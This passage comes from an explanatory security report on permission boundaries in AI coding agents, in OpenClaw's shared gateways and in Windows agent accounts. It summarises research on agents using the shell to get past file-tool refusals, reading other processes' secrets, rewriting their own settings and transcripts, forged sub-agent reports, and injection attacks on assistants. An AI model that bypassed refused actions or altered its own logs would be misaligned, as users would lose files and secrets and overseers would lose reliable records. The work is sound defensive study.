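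In a scripted run, a script replaces the model and issues the product's own tool calls. This shows whether the harness blocks an action, regardless of what a model would do. In a real-model run, the model receives a task and decides how to carry it out, which shows whether the action happens in practice. The researchers ran each real-model test five times.

Scripted runs and real-model runs can give opposite results. In two experiments, a file changed between the agent's read and its write. The scripted writes destroyed the newer change, except when they went through Claude Code's own write tool, which compares versions. But the change survived in all 99 valid real-model runs, because the model read the file again or only added to the end. Real-model runs alone would have suggested a protection that mostly didn't exist. A different model, or the same model under an injected instruction, might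 overwrite the change.

Five repetitions also leave a lot of uncertainty. Li and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion estimated from a small sample. If an action happens in all n runs, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is n/(n + 3.84), or 57 percent for five runs. If it never happens in five runs, the upper end is 43 percent. But one scripted success is enough to show that a harness permits an action in the version and mode tested.

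The researchers judged each run by the state of the container, because an agent's report can be wrong. One tool printed that it had deleted a file although the product had refused the command. They also counted a refusal only after confirming that the agent had tried the action.

### Writes outside the workspace

The first experiment tested attempts to write a marker file outside the workspace. The scripted runs used the file tool, a symbolic link, a relative path leading out of the folder, and a shell command.

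| Product | Default and edits modes | File tool in bypass mode | Shell command in bypass mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An approval prompt stopped the write | Wrote the file | Wrote the file |
| Codex CLI | A kernel sandbox stopped the write | Wrote the file | Wrote the file |
| Gemini CLI | The file tool refused | Refused | Wrote the file |

Gemini CLI's file tool has the most persistent check of the three. It resolves links and relative paths to their real locations, and it refuses even in bypass mode. The model still wrote the file through the shell in all five real-model runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had attacked the agent, which used the shell to finish its task.

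Codex CLI gave a different result because its sandbox restricts the process. In default and edits modes, the kernel blocks any write outside the permitted folders, whichever tool or program attempts it. A shell command can write outside those folders only in bypass mode, where the sandbox is off. Li and colleagues write in their discussion of this experiment that a shell command bypasses the checks of all three products, but their results table shows that the Codex CLI sandbox held in default and edits modes.

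Claude Code's approval prompt also held, but nobody was present to answer it in those runs. If a developer were present, the outcome would depend on their answer.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule that forbids reading or editing a path applies to the built-in file tools, to shell commands that Claude Code recognises as file commands, and to the targets of redirections. It doesn't apply to a script that opens the file itself. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that the agent can reach the same files through its built-in tools or through the shell and its child processes, and that a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.

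Checking access at the process level removes this difference. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes a Linux sandbox that hides withheld files from every command run inside it. A program that tries to open one gets only a "no such file" error.

### Network connections

The second experiment was a request for a page from an internal host, a machine reachable only from inside the network. Claude Code and Gemini CLI have built-in tools for fetching web pages, and both check the host. Codex CLI has no such tool. In the scripted runs, a shell command reached the host under all three products.

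With the real model, Codex CLI's agent reached the host every time, and Gemini CLI's did so in one run out of five. Claude Code's agent never tried. All three used the same model, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each product gives the model, such as its system prompt (standing instructions) and tools. They did not test these factors separately. The scripted runs had already shown that Claude Code's harness would have let the request through, so its agent failed to reach the host only because the model never made the request.

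The gap matters because internal hosts often trust any caller on their own network. Cloud machines, for example, can usually obtain credentials from a metadata service that only they can reach. Limiting Claude Code's fetch tool to one domain does not limit the shell, and Anthropic warns that the agent can still reach any address through other programs. The remedy is again to restrict the process. On Linux, for instance, Anthropic's sandbox runtime runs commands in a network namespace, which gives them a separate set of network connections.

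### What sub-agents inherit

Coding agents can start sub-agents to handle part of a task. A natural design would give a sub-agent less authority than its parent when, for example, the sub-agent only has to summarise a web page. Li and colleagues tested whether the three products do this, using five scripted runs of each product in each of the three modes. In all 45 runs, the sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could.

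Sub-agents inherit their parent's restrictions as well as its authority. Codex CLI's sandbox blocked the sub-agent wherever it blocked the parent, as Lampson's rule for confined programs requires. But delegation alone does not protect against prompt injection, because a sub-agent that follows instructions on a hostile page can use all the access its parent had.

The parent also has to identify the sender of each report it receives. Each harness labels a finished report with the sender's name. In a further test, the sub-agent put a false sender line in its report. Claude Code rewrote the false line, and Gemini CLI encoded the whole report so that the line could not pass as a real label. In Codex CLI, the false line looked the same as a genuine one. The test covered only the label, so it doesn't show whether a parent model would treat the false line as genuine.

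Stopping a task was unreliable too. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A program can therefore keep running with the user's permissions after the agent has stopped tracking it.

### Settings and saved sessions

All three agents could change their own settings files in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. The changes succeeded in all five runs for each of these pairings of agent and mode. The experiment did not test whether the products then adopt the new settings, but NVIDIA's rule against such writes is still a sensible precaution.

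Saved sessions have a similar weakness. Each product keeps a transcript and loads it when the user resumes a session. Li and colleagues added a forged record to the transcript, and all three products passed it to the model as a message from the user in all 24 runs. Their first forgery had failed because it was in the wrong format, and that failure could easily have been mistaken for a security check. In a control test, the products ignored a wrongly formatted record in all 18 runs, so they check a record's format but not its origin.

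A forged message grants no extra permissions, because a resumed session does not inherit the earlier session's permission mode. Li and colleagues do not count the behaviour as an exploit, since an attacker would need write access to the user's files. But every process under the user's account, including other agents, normally has that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so an investigator cannot rely on a transcript as an independent record.

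In all three products, text that an agent wrote to a memory file, which keeps notes between sessions, likewise came back as instructions in the next session. A note in the user-level file came back in every project. Deleting the file still left a copy of the text in the transcript.

### Reading another process's secrets

In the last experiment, a process under all three harnesses could read the environment variables of other processes running under the same account. These variables can include API keys and other secrets.

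Secrets are in the environment because many programs expect them there. Anthropic's *Environment variables*, for example, lists several variables through which Claude Code can receive a key. If a developer sets one in a shell, every program started from that shell receives the key, even if the program doesn't need it.

Linux presents information about each running process as a set of files, one of which holds the environment variables the program started with. When a second process tries to open this file, the kernel mainly checks whether both processes run under the same account. If they do, it normally allows the read. The second process doesn't need administrator rights, a software flaw to exploit, or any other connection to the first.

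The file shows the variables as they were when the program started. Li and colleagues found that a value assigned later never appears in it. A program that deletes a key from its environment after reading it will normally still expose the key in this file.

An allowlist helps little here because almost any program that can read a file can read this one. Claude Code already asked for approval when a process-listing command might print environment variables, and Anthropic extended this check to more forms of the command in version 2.1.290, one release number after the version in the study. The change covers an obvious way to read the variables, but a script can still open the same file directly.

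With the real model, the researchers asked each agent to read such a secret. Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs, and Claude Code's did so in four. Gemini CLI's agent masked the secret every time before printing it, but it had already read the value, so the masking kept the secret out of the output without protecting it from the agent. The test did not measure how often an agent would look for secrets unasked.

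Evidence from outside the study supports this. GitHub's *Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like pre-exec environment material* describes an automated test inside the company's own agent container. Processes running as the same user could read the environment variables that other processes had started with, some of which looked like tokens. A container that separates an agent from the host can still let the programs inside it read each other's data.

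The security vendor grith traced Claude Code 2.1.72 as it edited a single file. In under 18 seconds, it tried to open the environment files of 752 processes. The trace covers only one session of an older version, and attempts to open the files don't show that anyone misused their contents. But it suggests that such attempts can occur in ordinary work, which would make them hard to use as a sign of an attack.

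Several measures can prevent the exposure, and they differ in what they cover:

- **A separate account.** The kernel then refuses the read, since the accounts no longer match.
- **A process namespace.** McCanna, in *A better way to limit Claude Code access to Secrets*, starts Claude Code in its own namespace with a fresh set of process files. Both parts are necessary, because the old files would still list the neighbours. In this arrangement the harness is inside the namespace with its commands, so they may still be able to read the harness's own variables.
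- **Fewer inherited secrets.** Bernstein's *Environment variable isolation* describes a program that starts coding agents and gives each one only the variables it needs. Codex CLI has a setting that filters what its commands inherit, though according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, most developers leave it at the default without understanding what that does. An unofficial reference by brewpirate lists a similar option for Claude Code, which is off by default.
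- **A process closed to inspection.** The pseudonymous blogger oldeucryptoboi, in *The Upstream Proxy*, describes a Claude Code component that holds a token only in memory and blocks other processes from inspecting it. This protects programs that someone has written with the threat in mind.

Filtering removes a secret from the child process but not from the parent's starting environment. If the two processes share an account and can see each other, the child may read the parent's copy. Filtering therefore works best with a separate account or a process namespace.

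### How far the results apply

The study tests whether limits hold, not how often attacks succeed. The researchers chose 25 mechanisms that they could test safely in a container, so the share that failed is weak evidence about the rest. All the real-model results come from one model in non-interactive runs, and a new version of any of the products could change them.

The permission modes tested also limit how far the results apply to a typical user. The clearest failures of the file checks occurred in bypass mode, which Anthropic says to use only in containers and virtual machines where the agent cannot cause damage. Many users no longer see the approval prompts of default mode, because Anthropic now starts sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. The tests of file writes did not include auto mode.

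### The same gap in 290 public reports

Reports from users give some idea of what happens outside a test container. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. ("YOLO mode" is a common name for letting an agent run without approval.) Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated effect.

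In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around a limit on its built-in tools, as Li and colleagues saw in Gemini CLI. In 52, filters checked the text of a command but missed its effect. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval for everything, so bypass mode is in use well beyond isolated test machines. The categories overlap, and many reports have several causes.

Of the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, 42 percent involved system files, personal files or secrets on the machine but outside the project. Of the reports that recorded whether the user could recover, 40 percent described a permanent loss. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

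The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. The figures describe what people chose to report. Dramatic losses are more likely to appear than small ones, and a product with many users or a public bug tracker will have more reports. The study shows that the shell route causes real losses, but it can't show how often an average user will suffer one.

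Zhong and colleagues also compared the file protections of six harnesses as they stood in early 2026. The number of rules is the number of default patterns for allowing or blocking shell commands.

| Harness | Built-in tools inside the project | Built-in tools outside the project | Default shell rules | Shell sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
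| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse writes | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

Strict limits on an agent's built-in tools did not mean strict limits on its shell. Gemini CLI and Copilot refused all access outside the project through their file tools, but neither sandboxed shell commands unless the user turned that on. Cursor let its file tools go anywhere but sandboxed the shell by default. A buyer who compared only the file tools would misjudge both designs.

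"With fallback" means the harness offers to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it fails inside. Forty-one of the reports involved a sandbox poorly suited to the work, such as one that blocked a project's tests but left valuable files open to deletion. Repeated requests to leave the sandbox can lead users to turn it off altogether.

### A file system that records effects

As a remedy, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between an agent's commands and the real files. Each command can access the disk only through YoloFS, so a rule on a path applies to any program the command starts, and nobody has to list the programs that could open the file.

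YoloFS first keeps changes in a store separate from the real files. The agent sees a combined view, in which each path maps to a changed copy, an original file or nothing. Renaming a large file changes only this mapping, so YoloFS does not have to copy the contents. YoloFS also logs every change and by default marks the log after each command, so the agent can see which files a command changed and return to an earlier mark. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them.

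YoloFS can also stop an access before it happens, because undoing changes doesn't help once an agent has read a secret. For example, if a build script tries to read the user's private login key, the kernel pauses the script and shows the user the path and the operation. The read fails if the user refuses or doesn't answer in time. The user can save the answer as a rule for that path. The agent can't change rules or commit changes itself, because the kernel rejects both from any process running inside the YoloFS view.

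The researchers tested this on eleven tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. Codex CLI's sandbox blocked the command in every task. Codex CLI then asked the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox, showing the command but not the damage it would do.

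With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job, including one where a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The accepted changes were still waiting for the user's review, so the real files were unharmed. No people took part in the test, so it did not measure whether a user would have spotted them.

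A second test used 112 routine file tasks and counted how often the user had to act.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | User actions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions in Claude Code, but Codex CLI did equally well with its existing sandbox. The advantage of YoloFS over Codex CLI is that a user can judge a request to read a named file more easily than a request to run a long shell command outside the sandbox. The test could not measure that benefit because an automatic driver approved every request. The researchers also told the agents to use shell commands, so the figures provide little information about the built-in file tools.

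Reading and writing a large file on YoloFS took about as long as on Ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath it. In a trial with the Linux kernel's source code, the only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. YoloFS adds 2,700 lines of C to the kernel, and a mistake in that code could weaken every other boundary on the machine. It covers only files, so an agent's network connections and its signals to other processes need separate controls.

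## OpenClaw, where several agents and people share one account

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people reach through chat applications. One installation can run several agents for several people, whereas coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code usually work for one developer at a time. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025 and had 366,000 stars on GitHub by May 2026. Its developers say that it does not protect people who share an installation from each other.

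### One gateway for every conversation

The central program is the gateway, a daemon that holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other messaging services. OpenClaw's architecture overview also describes nodes, other computers or phones that connect to the gateway and carry out commands for it.

When a message arrives, the gateway checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. A stranger who sends a direct message receives a pairing code, which the operator has to approve. The gateway then selects a session, which is the stored conversation the message belongs to. OpenClaw builds a prompt from that session, the agent's long-term memory and the descriptions of its tools. The model makes tool calls until it has finished, and the gateway sends the answer back. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop in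 a family of similar agents, where timers can also start it.

Unless the operator sets up a sandbox, the agents' commands run on the gateway's host under the gateway's account. This account normally owns the transcripts, the agents' memory, the settings and the tokens for the messaging services. So every agent on the gateway has the same set of possible actions, A(u), and anyone allowed to message an agent can try to get it to take any of these actions.

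### The published trust model

As of September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports "one trust boundary per gateway", meaning each gateway is meant for a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares its authority. People who might attack each other need separate gateways.

By default, an unsandboxed agent can list, search and read every session on the gateway, including other people's, and can send messages to other agents. A sandboxed agent can reach only the sessions it started, but unsandboxed agents can read its transcript.

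The shared account is one reason not to treat sessions as private. In May 2026, OpenClaw warned that any process with access to the transcript files on disk could read them. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, reported a change of format at the end of August, but an SQLite database is also a file. An agent with a shell could therefore read a transcript even if the session tools blocked access. Limiting those tools still prevents accidents and restricts agents that have no shell or file tools.

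OpenClaw treats anyone who can change the gateway's settings or stored state as a trusted operator. The settings determine who may send messages, which tools the agents have and whether a sandbox is on. An unsandboxed agent with a shell can edit these settings through the shared account, so it has the same power as an operator, and so does anyone who can persuade it to make a change.

A session key selects a conversation but does not authorise anyone to read it. Similarly, the file name in Hardy's story of the compiler identified a file without showing that the user had a right to it. Because the gateway handles every session under one identity, the kernel can't determine whose session a process may read. OpenClaw rejects reports that assume the key is a login token. But it fixed a flaw, listed in GitLab's OpenClaw advisories, that let an outside service with permission to send events choose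 which session received them.

### What command approvals cover

OpenClaw can also restrict commands with an allowlist and ask a person about the rest. Its *Exec approvals* describes checks that go further than those in most of the coding agents. On a node, an approval applies to the exact arguments, working directory and program. On the gateway's host, OpenClaw confirms before launch that each command name still refers to the program the person reviewed. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to tie the approval to that file and refuses to run it if its contents have changed. It also refuses if it can't identify exactly one such file.

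As with the coding agents, an approved script can still load files that the approval doesn't cover. OpenClaw therefore describes approvals as guardrails for the operator's intent, not as isolation between hostile users. They aren't "a per-user auth boundary" either. Each allowlist belongs to an agent, so an entry created during one person's task also applies when someone else messages that agent.

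By default, commands run on the gateway's host or a node need neither an allowlist entry nor an approval. The project regards this as intended for a single trusted operator. An operator who turns approvals on still depends on the gateway to enforce them. GitLab's list includes a flaw that let a client without permission to approve commands do so by sending the approval as a chat message. The gateway acted as a confused deputy, carrying out the request through its own privileged connection.

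### Two colleagues and one agent

Suppose a company runs one gateway on an office server, and a payroll clerk and a support technician both use its agent through Slack. Of the two, only the clerk is allowed to read the payroll folder. The administrator gives the gateway's account access to the folder so that the agent can help the clerk.

The technician asks the agent what a colleague earns. Slack identifies the technician, and the gateway finds the name on its list of approved senders. The session key selects the technician's conversation. The model then requests the payroll file, and the kernel allows the read because the gateway's account has permission. All of these checks work, but none of them tests whether the technician is allowed to read the file.

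The problem grows with the number of users. Let P(i) be the set of actions that person i is entitled to have the agent perform. To serve n people fully, the account needs

A(u) ⊇ P(1) ∪ P(2) ∪ … ∪ P(n).

If the agent can run arbitrary code, each person can ask for anything in A(u), including actions that only a colleague is allowed to take. The model may refuse, but no access rule requires it to. Adding one person with special access therefore increases what everyone else can obtain.

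The technician may not need the payroll file if the clerk has already discussed salaries with the agent. OpenClaw can keep a separate direct-message conversation for each person, but according to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, this does not restrict the session tools. Private information can also leak when no one is looking for it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a student who tells a laboratory's shared agent about a medical appointment on Friday. Another student later asks the agent who is free that day, and the answer may draw on what the first student said.

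The administrator has several ways to protect the payroll data:

| Change | What the technician could still obtain through the agent |
|---|---|
| Separate direct-message conversations | The payroll file, and the clerk's transcript through the session tools |
| Session tools limited to the current conversation | The payroll file, and the transcript through the shell |
| Guest role with a required sandbox and no view of others' sessions | Neither, if the gateway and sandbox enforce the limits correctly |
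| Separate gateway under another account without payroll access | Neither, because the kernel refuses access to both |

The guest role applies when the technician signs in to the gateway under a verified identity. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, an administrator can set which sessions and agents a role may use and require a sandbox for the role's new sessions. This is an improvement for a cooperative team, but the gateway itself enforces the role, so a flaw in the gateway could expose everything its account can reach.

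### Whether the defaults are a vulnerability

OpenClaw closes reports that show only that one user's agent can read another user's session under the default settings. The project reasonably argues that it never promised to separate users within a gateway, and that it couldn't keep such a promise while their agents ran unsandboxed shells under one account.

OpenClaw does accept reports that a limit configured by an administrator has failed, which it distinguishes from reports about protections it never offered. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-fwjq-xwfj-gv75* (2026) recorded a flaw in which one session tool ignored a configured visibility limit.

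OpenClaw's documentation increasingly supports sharing a gateway. In May, its security page described a personal assistant and recommended one user per machine. The page accepted a shared company agent only for business use by people within one trust boundary. By October, *Team setup* explained how a whole team could use one gateway and called the defaults for group chats "already team-shaped". In group chats, the agent replies by default only in rooms that an administrator has listed, and only when someone mentions it. These defaults restrict who can start the agent, but not what each approved colleague can obtain. Roles could limit that, but *Identity and roles* notes that they are off unless an administrator configures them.

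The default for session access has also loosened. In February, OSV's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) rated the exposure of one user's transcripts to another as medium severity (6.9 out of 10), though it described the risk as low for single users and trusted teams. The fix limited an agent by default to its current session and any sessions started from it. By September the default again covered every session on the gateway, and the project listed complaints about this default among findings it does not treat as vulnerabilities.

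"Trust" is also an ambiguous standard for a workplace. Colleagues may trust each other not to steal passwords but have no right to see each other's salaries or medical appointments. A trusted colleague can also forward a document that contains a prompt injection. The team guide explains that a gateway is one trust domain, but an administrator who thinks only of hostile outsiders could easily conclude that an ordinary office qualifies as one.

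The defaults are a poor choice for an office, although the project is right that they do not break a boundary it promised. The narrower default would prevent many accidental disclosures, and teams that want to share every session could change one setting.

OpenClaw can also behave unexpectedly for reasons other than shared use. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) includes a report from someone who connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram, after which the agent began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

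### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested how well OpenClaw and three similar agents withstand a hostile user or add-on. IronClaw reimplements the OpenClaw concept with security as its main aim. Nanobot is deliberately small, with fewer than 6,000 lines in its core loop. NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its network connections.

In eleven of the sixteen attacks, the attacker was just someone who could message the agent. The other five used a malicious skill, an add-on that describes how to do a task and may include its own programs. The researchers mostly kept the recommended default settings, but they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default even though its documentation recommends it.

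Each agent ran in a virtual machine that the researchers reset before every test. They monitored kernel events to see what the agent had done. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The model was Qwen3.5-122b, whose weights anyone can download.

The table gives the number of successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
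|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and downloaded programs | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent's code, settings and secrets on the host | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
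| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

All four agents gave one user's secret to another user. All four also sent an unsolicited message to a third person at the attacker's request. Pirch and colleagues found no protection against either attack in any of the products.

Sandboxing worked much better. Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five attacks on the host, and NemoClaw's container stopped four. NemoClaw was also the only agent to block requests to arbitrary web addresses. But every attack between users or between skills still succeeded in NemoClaw, because its container isolates them from the host but not from one another.

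Small mistakes weakened otherwise useful sandboxes. An attacker could change IronClaw's configuration and extract NemoClaw's system prompt. Pirch and colleagues say few attacks succeeded against IronClaw partly because it has fewer features, which made four attacks inapplicable. The same number succeeded against Nanobot, although only one attack was inapplicable to it.

OpenClaw's failure against every attack was partly due to the model. With GPT-5.5, and without rewritten attack prompts, only five of the sixteen attacks succeeded, one of which gave a user's secret to another user. IronClaw's results changed little, from seven successful attacks to six. In the attack that no longer succeeded, GPT-5.5 read the other user's secret but returned only a redacted version.

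The researchers tested OpenClaw version 2026.4.15, released after the February fix to the session tools but before version 2.0. Data could also pass between users outside the session tools. For example, direct messages could share one main session unless the operator had configured them otherwise.

OpenClaw's developers could object that the study assumes hostile users on one gateway, a setup OpenClaw doesn't support. Pirch and colleagues argue that a system should be reasonably secure without expert configuration, because ordinary users can't be expected to know which settings are safe. They suggest isolating users by giving each person a separate session store and tool workspace. This would prevent many leaks through the shared conversation, but commands from different workspaces would also need separate accounts or sandboxes.

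### Separate gateways, accounts and hosts

OpenClaw advises separate gateways for people who don't trust each other, ideally under separate operating-system users or on separate hosts. Two gateways under the same account would keep conversations separate in normal use, but a shell command in one could still read the other's files. The gateways also need separate credentials, because a payroll service, for example, can't distinguish between two gateways that use the same token.

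Separate accounts also limit the damage from ordinary bugs. One flaw in GitLab's list was in a cleanup routine that ended every process on the machine matching a pattern, without checking that OpenClaw had started it. If OpenClaw had run under its own ordinary account, the routine could not have ended other users' processes.

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool called Fleet, which gives each customer a complete gateway in its own container. Each container has its own files, credentials, messaging accounts and network, and limits on memory and the number of processes. The separate networks prevent direct connections between containers but do not restrict outbound internet traffic. OpenClaw recommends stronger container isolation or small virtual machines for riskier workloads, and separate machines for hostile customers.

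Separate containers can share an operating-system account. When Docker runs with administrator privileges, Fleet starts each container under the user ID of the person who launched it. Several customers' gateways can therefore have the same user ID on the host, and the container boundary keeps their files apart. A process that escaped from one container with that ID could read the other customers' files. The host's administrator can read them directly, so every customer has to trust whoever runs the machine.

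## Windows agent accounts, which give the agent its own identity

OpenClaw leaves operators to create separate accounts themselves. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that Windows would create them for agents. The first product to use them was Copilot Actions, an agent that operates ordinary applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. According to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), the agent runs under a separate standard account, which has no administrator rights, instead of the user's account. It also has its own Windows session and desktop, so it can work while the user does something else. Microsoft calls this environment the agent workspace.

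Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) gives the rules for the preview. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for every user of the machine. Agents can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. At first, the only way to keep agents out of these folders was to turn the whole feature off. Later preview builds added a consent prompt and let the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time or never allow it. The choice applies to all six folders together.

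### How Windows decides an access

The access token that a process inherits lists the security identifier (SID) of its account and the SIDs of the groups to which the account belongs. Each file has an access control list. An entry in this list names one SID and allows or denies certain rights, such as reading or writing. When a process tries to open a file, the check works as follows:

1. The process requests the file and specifies the rights it needs.
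2. The kernel goes through the list in order and considers only entries whose SID also appears in the token.
3. If one of these entries denies a right that the kernel has not yet granted, the request fails.
4. Once the entries have allowed every requested right, the kernel returns a handle, a reference to the open file that carries those rights.
5. If the list ends before that, the request fails.

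Suppose a user asks an agent to update a sales report in Documents, and the report contains a hidden instruction to read the file where the user's browser keeps its login cookies. That file is in a private part of the user's profile, and its access control list has entries only for the user, the administrators and the operating system. The agent's token contains the agent's own SID and some general groups, such as Authenticated Users, which covers every account that has signed in. None of these match an entry in the list, so the kernel denies the agent access to the file.

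The report's access control list has one more entry. When the user agreed to share Documents, Windows gave the agent's account permission to read and write there, and the files in the folder inherited that permission. The entry matches the agent's SID, so the kernel lets the agent open the report. The agent can't list the profile folder that contains Documents, but it can still reach the report because Windows by default lets accounts pass through folders they can't list.

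Both results would be the same whether the agent used a file tool, a shell command or a script it had just written. A formula shows how much the new account changes. Let T be the set of SIDs in a process's token, and let F(s) be the set of files that have an entry allowing SID s to read them. If no list contains a deny entry, the process can read

⋃ F(s), over all s in T.

The user's token and the agent's token both contain general groups such as Everyone, so the agent can still access any file open to those groups. A separate account blocks the agent only from files restricted to the user personally or to groups that the agent is not in.

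### What the separate account gains

The main benefit of a separate account is that the agent starts without access to the user's private files and settings. Microsoft also runs MCP servers under agent accounts, and according to its documentation, these servers have no direct access to the user's files, registry settings, credentials or open windows. The user has to grant exceptions, whereas an agent running under the user's own account can access everything the user can until someone blocks it.

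A separate account also limits the agent's access to the user's processes, because Windows by default does not let an ordinary account read the memory of another account's processes or end them. This blocks the method that all three coding agents could use in tests by Li and colleagues to read the environment variables of neighbouring processes. The separate session adds protection because programs on a shared desktop can read the clipboard and send keystrokes to each other's windows.

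A third gain is a log that names the agent. According to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025), administrators can use the normal Windows event logs to see what agent accounts have done. A standard account can't edit the Windows security log, while Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. However, Windows records access to individual files only if an administrator has turned on auditing for them. An entry also can't show whether the agent was following the user or an injected instruction.

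Finally, the user can withdraw the agent's permission without losing their own. This is impossible under a shared account because any access-control entry that kept the agent out would also keep the user out. Withdrawal affects only later requests because Windows checks permission when a process opens a file. A handle that is already open keeps its rights, and the agent may have made copies.

### What the agent still shares with the user

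The six folders hold much of what an ordinary user would miss most. An agent with access to them can delete family photographs or overwrite a thesis, and the separate account does not prevent this. The account better protects passwords, browser data and application settings, which are stored elsewhere in the profile.

Agents can also open any folder that all authenticated users can open, such as the machine's public folders, and run any application installed for all users. Microsoft suggests installing an application only for particular users if agents should not run it.

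Both accounts depend on the same kernel, so a flaw that gives a standard account administrator rights would end the separation. Microsoft chose a separate session because it uses fewer resources than a full virtual machine for common tasks. That trade-off is reasonable for organising files, but less so for running unknown programs.

The account doesn't restrict network access either. MCP servers in an agent session can use the internet, so an agent can send out whatever it can read. The account also doesn't limit what the agent can do with a credential the user gives it. If the user signs in to a mail service inside the agent's session, the service treats the agent's requests as the user's.

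Permission can also spread between MCP servers. Windows grants file access to the host app, the program through which the user works with the servers, and every server in that app gets the same access. A user who lets a document server read files also lets a calendar server in the same app read them. The servers have an identity separate from the user's but not from each other's, which is the problem OpenClaw's users have on a smaller scale.

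### Accounts that last for one session

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). Developers list the files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC enforces the list with one of several kinds of container. One kind, process isolation, restricts a program within the user's own environment. Microsoft recommends it for coding agents, which need to respond quickly. Another, session isolation, runs the program in a separate session under its own account and is meant for long tasks or agents that need a desktop.

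In *MXC Internals*, Holmwood (2026) traced session isolation through the published source code. MXC has Windows create an agent account, share the requested folders with it, start the session and run the program. At the end, Windows stops the session and deletes the account. The operating system component that sets the account's exact privileges was not public, so Holmwood could not tell from the code whether the agent has all the rights of an ordinary local user.

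Sharing a folder also shares everything beneath it, so a request to share a whole drive could undo most of the separation. Microsoft therefore added a filter that drops requests for drives, the Windows folder and several other top-level folders. In a code comment, Microsoft calls the filter an "emergency mitigation" and says the proper fix belongs in Windows itself, which applies each grant to the whole folder tree. The filter compares only the text of each path, so it misses links to blocked folders and some alternative spellings of their paths. A denylist of commands has the same weakness, but it matters less here because the program that sets up the session makes the requests. The agent can exploit the gap only if it can influence that program.

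At the time, the project warned that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". In October 2026, Microsoft announced in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that MXC was generally available. Windows would "soon" use Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to help distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy*, reported that policies for managing process containers across a company's machines would also come later.

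Microsoft's support page for the original agent workspace, last updated in December 2025, still calls it an experimental preview. Microsoft's late-2026 developer overview, *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, lists both process isolation and session containers as options. In its coding agent example, the agent runs in the user's session, and only its tool calls and generated code go into containers. So a Windows user in late 2026 can't assume that an agent has its own account, even if it uses MXC. GitHub Copilot CLI, for example, uses process isolation.

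### How Codex uses separate accounts on Windows

OpenAI gave Codex separate accounts on Windows mainly because it needed a reliable way to block network traffic. According to Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the first prototype ran commands under the user's account and needed no administrator rights. It created a synthetic SID, which belongs to no real account, and gave it write access to the workspace but denied it write access to certain settings folders there, including the one that holds Git's configuration.

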